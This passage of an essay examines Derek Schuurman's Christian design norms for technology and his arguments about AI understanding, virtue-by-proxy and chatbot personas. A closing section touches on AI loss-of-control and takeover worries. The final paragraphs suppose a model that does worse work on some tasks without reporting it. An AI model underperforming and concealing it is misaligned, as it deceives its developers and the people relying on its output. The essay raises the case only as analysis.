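Samuel Stonehouse, a mechanical engineering graduate, told Mei that Calvin doesn't teach students how to make such choices, for example when one design is cheaper but less caring. *There is a structural failure in Calvin's engineering program* (2018), a student's article in Calvin Chimes, was harsher and reported that the advice in these cases was to "let go and let God". Mark Michmerhuizen, who teaches electrical engineering at Calvin, told Mei that a framework can't produce a mature Christian engineer any more than a full toolbox can make someone a carpenter.

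Ermer and VanderLeest had already proposed a more definite method in *Using Design Norms To Teach Engineering Ethics* (2002). They put the norms into a *decision matrix*, in which engineers score each possible design on both ethical and technical criteria. Engineers usually multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

Suppose a company makes a tracker for people with dementia. One version sends the wearer's location to the family all day, and scores 9 out of 10 for care but 3 for justice, because it takes away the wearer's privacy. Another sends the location only when the wearer leaves an agreed area, and scores 6 for care and 8 for justice. With equal weights, the second version wins by 14 points to 12. If the company counts care twice, the first wins by 21 to 20, so the result depends on the weights, which the norms don't supply.

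Adding up scores can also hide a serious failure. One student told Mei that e-cigarettes are compact, fairly energy-efficient and attractive, and meet almost every norm except caring for people. If an e-cigarette scores 9 on seven norms and 1 on care, it gets 64 points, while a dull, harmless product that scores 7 on everything gets 56. Mei writes that at Calvin a failure of care counts as a flaw in the whole design. Care then has something like a veto, which it doesn't have in a simple total.

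Giving justice a score out of ten is also an odd use of a theory that Schuurman values as a defence against reductionism. Ermer and VanderLeest do it because they think students are more likely to adopt an ethical standard when it is less abstract.

Dooyeweerd's order shows which aspects build on which, not which matter most, so it doesn't justify ranking Schuurman's norms with faith and ethics at the top. A fixed ranking would also elevate some aspects above others, and Ebsworth values the scheme because it helps to prevent this.

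In his slides, Schuurman says instead that the norms "work together" and that love and care sum them all up. This is good advice for a designer who hasn't yet looked hard enough for a solution that respects every norm, but it is less useful to one who has looked and found nothing, as Volkswagen's engineers roughly had. Even so, love and care rule out secretly polluting other people's air, and the company could have sold fewer diesels.

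### What reviewers found missing

In Books & Culture, VanderLeest calls the discussion of the historical, lingual, social, aesthetic and faith norms "a bit light" and suggests adding humility as a norm. VanderLeest (2006), in *Justice and Humility in Technology Design*, had written that people usually think of humility as a quality of engineers and seldom apply it to what engineers make. He thought that, as a design norm, it might mean more emphasis on reliability, more feedback from users and a recognition that people are limited and make mistakes.

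Schuurman's faith norm already covers reliability, and user feedback could come under communication, so only human fallibility is new. It fits Schuurman's remark to the Beatrice Institute in 2022, nine years after the book, that even sinless programmers would make mistakes. A program designed with humility might have an undo button or let a nurse override it. But humility isn't one of Dooyeweerd's aspects, so adding it means including whatever seems important instead of deriving the norms from his list, though that may be no bad thing.

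Groothuis thinks the ethical norm seems to overlap with all the others, since every norm concerns what people morally ought to do. He still doesn't find the section redundant, because it deals with technology's direct effects on people. The confusion arises partly because Dooyeweerd used "ethical" narrowly, for love and care. Calvin's summaries avoid it by calling this norm "caring". But Schuurman reintroduces the overlap by saying that love and care sum up all eight norms.

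A blogger who reviewed the book found its treatment of intellectual property dry and complained that it barely mentions social media. VanderLeest, by contrast, found "fascinating excursions" in the material on justice. More seriously, the blogger argued that people make intellectual property laws, can change them, and may write them to favour certain groups. Calvin University's newer summary includes, under justice, the question of whether a design respects copyright. That question is sensible for a student project, but a copyright law can itself be unjust, so the norm ought to apply to the law as well.

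Schuurman supplemented the book's coverage of these topics with other sources in *CSC360*, a course he taught at Redeemer. The syllabus lists readings on intellectual property from Sara Baase's textbook *A Gift of Fire* and an essay on open-source software. Social networking has its own week, with a reading and a talk by Sherry Turkle, who criticizes the effect of digital devices on conversation.

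### Using the norms without the theology

Gayle Ermer, who chaired Calvin's engineering department, told Mei that the norms are not only for Christian engineers, although they come from a Christian understanding of people as "redemptive agents in the world". Much of the list is already familiar outside Christian colleges. Foster and colleagues compare it with the requirements of ABET, which accredits engineering degrees. ABET expects graduates to consider whether a design is safe and good for the public, and how it affects society, culture, the economy and the environment around the world.

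A reader who rejects the theology can therefore use most of the norms as they stand. She would keep the half of the faith norm about reliability and drop the half about trusting God, though she might still worry that people trust their phones too much. Calvin University's newer summary also includes a question about which "liturgical practices" go with a device, meaning the habits that shape what people love. An atheist could ask the same question about checking her phone before getting out of bed.

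An unbeliever who uses these norms loses Schuurman's reason for thinking they bind everyone, which is that God made the world so that people flourish by following them. She would need another reason, such as the welfare of the people a design affects. That would easily support care and justice, but it wouldn't explain why each of Dooyeweerd's later aspects should have its own norm. Schuurman has no reason to mind if unbelievers use the list, since he thinks God's common grace reaches them too.

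### In the classroom

Calvin, Dordt, Redeemer, Bethel, The King's University and other schools have used the book in final courses for computing and engineering students, according to Calvin University's page for teachers. Calvin's version is Schuurman's *CS 384 Perspectives on Computing*. At Redeemer, Schuurman expected students to list Dooyeweerd's aspects and explain how they can inform design. Each student led a class on the week's readings, with a handout summarising the relevant norms, and reported on how another book related to the norms. Calvin also tells students on a computing project to consider the norms when they make their first design decisions, such as whether the software uses bandwidth wisely and has accessibility features.

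The Christian Educators Journal reviewer, who works in a school, turned the norms into questions. The lingual question is whether the reviewer can set up a universal remote control by reading the instructions, and the aesthetic question is "Why is the VCR still flashing 12:00?" These are easier to remember than Dooyeweerd's terms, though the VCR question could fit equally well under communication. Bishop thinks the book's own discussion questions are excellent for small groups. Anderson calls the chapter on norms and aspects "superb", and Groothuis planned to require the book in his course on Christian ethics and modern culture at Denver Seminary.

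The scholarly journals that reviewed the book were close to its tradition or its subject. Calvin University's list includes a 2014 review in *Philosophia Reformata*, a journal for the kind of philosophy Dooyeweerd founded. Charles Veenstra reviewed the book in 2015 for *Pro Rege*, which Dordt publishes. Russell Bjork's review appeared in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* in 2014, and a catalogue entry for the review describes the book as "a broad but thorough overview" that draws heavily on writers in Kuyper's tradition.

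There is much less evidence about what students do with the norms afterwards. Michmerhuizen told Mei that they still shape how he thinks about his work, but influenced him less than they should have when he was a student. Stonehouse said they could seem like a "checklist" to complete at the end of a project, and the Calvin Chimes writer had compared the way Calvin taught them to tedious government regulations. These are opinions about one engineering programme, not about Schuurman's book. There seems to be no published study comparing designs by graduates who had studied the norms with designs by graduates who hadn't, which would be needed to learn whether the norms change anyone's work.

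## Artificial intelligence and the limits of machine minds

Schuurman gives artificial intelligence only a few pages in the 2013 book, at the end of the chapter on creation (pp. 48–52, according to Calvin University's companion site). He returns to robots later, in discussing the ethical norm.

Schuurman had been asking about machine minds for years before he wrote *Shaping a Digital World*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schuurman (2005) compared the ambition to build a conscious being with the pride of Babel and asked whether a computer might count as a person without being human. In *Forming a Christian View of Computer Technology*, another paper from his time at Redeemer, he left open whether a machine could ever become self-aware. He is firmer in the book, at least about language, which he argues computers can never understand.

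### The argument from norms

Ebsworth reports the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding language belongs to the aspects of reality that have norms as well as laws.
2. Only a free and responsible subject can act in those aspects.
3. Only human beings are free and responsible subjects.
4. Therefore computers can never understand the meaning of language.

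Understanding plausibly involves norms, because a person can make mistakes in a way that a falling stone cannot. For example, a tenant who thinks "lessor" means the person paying the rent has misunderstood the word.

It is harder to accept that understanding requires responsibility. A two-year-old understands "milk" long before anyone holds her responsible for what she says. Schuurman could reply that humans normally grow up to be responsible, but that reply relies on the child being human rather than on any responsibility she has now.

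Most of the argument therefore depends on the premise that only human beings are free and responsible subjects. If language is one of the normative aspects, this premise already implies that only human beings understand language. Anyone who doubts that conclusion has the same reason to doubt the premise, so the argument is circular unless Schuurman has separate grounds for the premise.

Schuurman's grounds are biblical. Ebsworth mentions Genesis 2:7, where God forms a man from dust and breathes life into him, and Ezekiel 37, where dry bones join together and grow flesh but stay dead until breath enters them. Ezekiel's vision illustrates well Schuurman's point that assembling the right parts isn't enough. But in Genesis 7:22 animals have the breath of life too, so breath can't be what makes someone a responsible user of language. The texts also don't settle what God might do with a machine.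 Alan Turing made this point in 1950, suggesting that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

The image of God looks like a better ground, since Genesis gives it to human beings and not to animals. Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* reports a 2024 talk in which Schuurman called it something AI can never achieve. Theologians disagree about what the image is. If it is a capacity such as reason, a machine that could reason would seem to share in it. If it is a status that God confers, no machine can earn it, but lacking it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a sentence. Angels are an awkward case for Schuurman, because in the Bible they talk, obey and sometimes rebel, and they aren't human. He could limit his premise to earthly creatures, but he would still need a reason why a machine couldn't be another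 exception.

### What a functionalist would reply

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, much as a clock can be made of brass or quartz. Suppose a program answers questions about a lease, flags an ambiguous clause, asks which meaning the landlord intended, and corrects its answers when he explains. Functionalists would say the program understands the lease if it can do all this and enough other things. They could explain freedom in the same way, as the ability to respond to reasons.

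Schuurman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists functionalism among the "philosophical pitfalls" for people without a biblical view of what exists, but doesn't argue against it. He complains that people ask what a machine can do before asking what it is. A functionalist would answer that these are the same question for minds, because a mind is defined by what it does.

Schuurman's position is strongest when he applies it to people. A man with advanced dementia may be able to do very little, but he is still a person. This is a good reason not to make human worth depend on performance, but it doesn't show that a machine would lack a mind even if it performed well enough.

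Nothing a machine does could count against Schuurman's argument. As a graduate student in computer vision in the early 2000s, he thought self-driving cars were unlikely to be feasible, but he admits in the 2019 article that engineers demonstrated them within about a decade. His claim about language can't be proved wrong as that prediction was, because a computer that talks perfect sense is still not a human subject. A philosophical claim doesn't have to be testable, but this one doesn't help predict what computers will be able to do next, and their mistakes don't support it.

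### Andrew Basden's two answers

Andrew Basden, who also relies on Dooyeweerd, developed AI systems in the 1980s. His *An Integrated Understanding of AI* (2024) discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known argument against machine understanding. Searle imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word of it, and he concludes that a computer running a program doesn't either. One common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and room does understand Chinese.

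Basden thinks both sides overlooked an obvious answer, that the understanding is in the rule book, where its human authors put it. A modern language model learns patterns from vast amounts of text instead of following such handwritten rules, but Basden can say that people wrote the text. This explains where the machine's abilities came from, but it doesn't answer Searle's question of whether the machine understands. A Chinese dictionary also contains its authors' knowledge, and it doesn't understand Chinese.

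Basden makes more progress with Dooyeweerd's distinction between functioning as a subject and functioning as an object. A computer functions as a subject only in the first four aspects, from the numerical to the physical. It takes up space and uses electricity whatever anyone thinks of it. In the later aspects it functions as an object, through the people who design and use it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a dooy.info page Basden compiled, therefore answers the question of whether computers can be like humans with "No!" for functioning as a subject and "Yes!" when both kinds of functioning are included.

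Basden therefore agrees with Schuurman on the strict question, and assumes that only humans are subjects in the later aspects. But he can also explain why it makes sense to say that a computer wrote a letter or won at chess. In *The Artificial Intelligence Question*, on dooy.info, he argues that the debate never ends because people keep contrasting one property of humans with one property of machines, such as mind with matter or freedom with determinism. Schuurman comes close to doing this when he makes so much depend on freedom.

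Basden also makes a testable prediction that AI will work more reliably in the earlier aspects, where laws fix the result (3 + 4 is always 7), than in later ones such as language, where several descriptions may be equally valid. He uses this to explain why AI was better at reading X-rays than at conversation. In the same article, he judged that GPT used language less well than most three-year-olds.

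### Care robots, weapons and Asimov's laws

Groothuis notes that the book discusses interaction between robots and humans under the ethical norm. The companion site has questions for students about which norms apply to robots that look after elderly people, and how a Christian should respond to autonomous lethal robots in war. In the 2019 article, Schuurman still lists both as open questions.

By 2024, Schuurman was arguing in *The Problem with Chatbot Personas* (Christian Scholar's Review) that some roles require empathy, companionship and wisdom, and that people can't hand these roles over to machines "regardless of how well they perform". He also cites Sherry Turkle's warning about being stranded in relationships "that are only about one person".

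This argument is more persuasive for some robots than for others. A robot that lifts an old woman out of bed may save her daughter's back and leave the two of them more time to talk, but one that chats to her so that her daughter needn't visit is taking over the daughter's role. The hardest case is a woman whom nobody would visit anyway, because showing that the robot isn't a person doesn't show that she would be better off alone. To show that, Schuurman needs Turkle's point that such relationships can do harm, which evidence about lonely people could support or weaken.

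His view of responsibility applies more directly to weapons. A human still decides when a remotely operated drone fires, but an autonomous weapon selects its own target. If machines can't be responsible, nobody can blame the weapon for killing a farmer it has mistaken for a soldier. The commander who deployed it and the company that built it would have to answer for the farmer's death. This doesn't settle whether such weapons are ever permissible.

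The companion site also has questions on whether ethics can be reduced to an algorithm, and whether Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics" would be enough for robots. In Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. One difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. A surgeon cuts people open for their own good, and a care robot might have to decide whether to bring a diabetic man the cake he has asked for.

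Schuurman later gave his own answer, that nobody can reduce virtue to mathematical computations or an algorithm. He is probably right that nobody can write a complete list of rules for good conduct. But nobody has written a complete list of rules for good English either, and language models learned to write it from examples. So a machine might behave well without anyone reducing ethics to rules, although Schuurman means more by virtue than good behavior.

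### From language to responsibility

Schuurman is less definite in *A Christian Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (VanderLeest and Schuurman, 2015) than in the book. He and VanderLeest say they won't presume to settle what it means to be human. They list some possible attributes and end by calling for responsibility and humility.

The 2019 article, which Schuurman posted as a draft in January 2018, focuses more on method. He argues that Christians should begin with ontology, the question of what humans and machines are, and only then decide how to use AI. The published version adds a warning that treating machines like people raises their status and makes human beings seem less distinctive. He built much of his later writing on this idea.

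In *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, Schuurman (2023) turns from language to morality. Drawing on Aristotle, he says that a morally responsible agent must have a choice about what it does and be aware of what it is doing. He argues that an AI system has no choice because, once training has fixed its network's numerical weights, the same input always leads to the same output. Even its apparently random choices come from deterministic algorithms. He also says it has no more awareness than a spreadsheet, and quotes the description of a language model as "a stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without reference to meaning.

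Schuurman's point about choice proves less than he wants. If an engineer connected the system to a source of true physical randomness, its outputs would no longer be predetermined, but nobody would call it free because of that. Many philosophers also think that people can be responsible even if physics determines what they do. The system's lack of awareness would be a better reason, but Schuurman merely asserts it by comparing the system to a spreadsheet.

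According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility also require a causal connection between the person and the outcome. AI systems do cause outcomes, so the dispute is about choice and awareness.

In the 2023 article, Schuurman also adapts a more constructive idea from the computer scientist Nick Breems. Programmers might give a machine "virtue-by-proxy" by designing it to behave as a virtuous person would. A humble programmer expects errors and writes code to catch them, and a self-driving car could imitate a courteous driver. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the virtues would come from the raters instead of the programmers. Schuurman sees many limits to this. Raters disagree, they usually only say which of two or more answers they prefer, and it is hard to imagine a program with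 anything like courage. He concludes that virtue-by-proxy will have "extremely limited" practical use.

Schuurman's argument is stronger in the second half of the article, where he asks how AI affects its users' habits. An app can remind someone to exercise or pray, while a streaming service that starts the next episode automatically encourages sloth. His argument extends the book's claim that technology is not neutral, and it would hold whether or not machines have minds.

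### Machines that pretend to be people

In November 2024 Schuurman described a chatbot he had set up to imitate C. S. Lewis. When he greeted it as "Jack", it replied that the name was "given to me by my family and friends". He objects that such personas blur the line between people and machines and so cause "ontological confusion", a phrase he had also used in 2023. He wants chatbots not to present themselves as persons, and approves of a second answer about Lewis because it contained no first-person pronouns. A few months before making this objection, he had presented a "Pascal-bot" at a conference, according to the list of talks on Calvin University's *Christian Wisdom for the Age of AI*.

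This norm is more convincing than the argument about language and doesn't depend on it, since a functionalist can also see that the chatbot isn't Lewis. But avoiding "I" fixes only part of the problem, because a chatbot can misreport Lewis's opinions just as easily in the third person. The norm also fits badly with virtue-by-proxy. In 2023 Schuurman recommended friendly interfaces and suggested that software might imitate empathy, but a program already pretends to be a person when it tells a widow "I'm sorry for your loss."

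Schuurman repeats the objection in an undated Theopolis Institute essay that cites work from 2026. He is replying to Jonathan Barlow, who describes AI as made in the image of man, a description Schuurman thinks will blur the same line. He prefers McLuhan's idea that tools extend a limited human ability, as a car extends the foot, and may weaken the ability they extend. But he agrees with Barlow that Christians shouldn't look for human uniqueness in doing things better than machines. This is wise, since anyone who bases human dignity on writing better essays or playing better chess has a weaker case each time machines improve.

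In the Theopolis essay, Schuurman calls design norms for responsible AI a crucial area for future research. He says he explores some of these norms in "The Challenges and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence", which Calvin University lists as a 2026 article in *Christian Higher Education*. The clearest norm in the essay itself is the one he gives his students, which is not to create machines that pretend to be human.

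Schuurman still holds that human beings are unique and that machines can't be responsible. Since 2013 he has added virtue-by-proxy, the warning about personas and the worry that people will lose abilities they hand over to AI. He now gives less prominence to the argument that computers can't understand language and relies more directly on the image of God.

### Alignment and loss of control

Schuurman briefly mentions the danger that people could lose control of AI. In 2019 he cited warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, said such threats "may seem far-fetched", and called job losses the more immediate concern. In 2023 he gave a paragraph to the "value alignment" problem of steering AI towards human goals. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they can't effectively interfere with. He also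 mentioned Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the earth into paper clips. He didn't estimate the risk or propose a way to reduce it.

His argument about understanding doesn't answer this concern, because Wiener's machine doesn't need to understand anything to be dangerous. Basden says that AI won't take over, since it would have to capture the laws of every aspect more completely than humans do. But an army can conquer a country without understanding its poetry, and an AI system might likewise need to surpass people in only a few respects.

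AI systems can now do much more than when Schuurman and Basden made these judgements. By late 2026 they had produced mathematical proofs that passed Lean, a program for checking proofs. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the proofs don't depend on a generous reader to make sense of them. "Stochastic parrot" is a poor description of such a system, and so is Basden's comparison with a three-year-old. The proofs are easier to reconcile with Basden's ranking of the aspects, since mathematics comes early in Dooyeweerd's list. They don't affect Schuurman's premise that only human beings are responsible subjects.

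A different kind of case would be a bigger problem for virtue-by-proxy. Suppose a company trains a model to do careful work on every task, and later finds that the model does worse work on some tasks without reporting it. If nobody at the company intended this, the model's behaviour isn't a proxy for anyone's virtue or vice.

Schuurman's view of responsibility is more useful here than his view of language. In 2023 he quoted a statement that people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are responsible for it and for its "foreseeable effects". OpenAI might have said that it couldn't foresee this effect, but it couldn't say that if the effect happened again.
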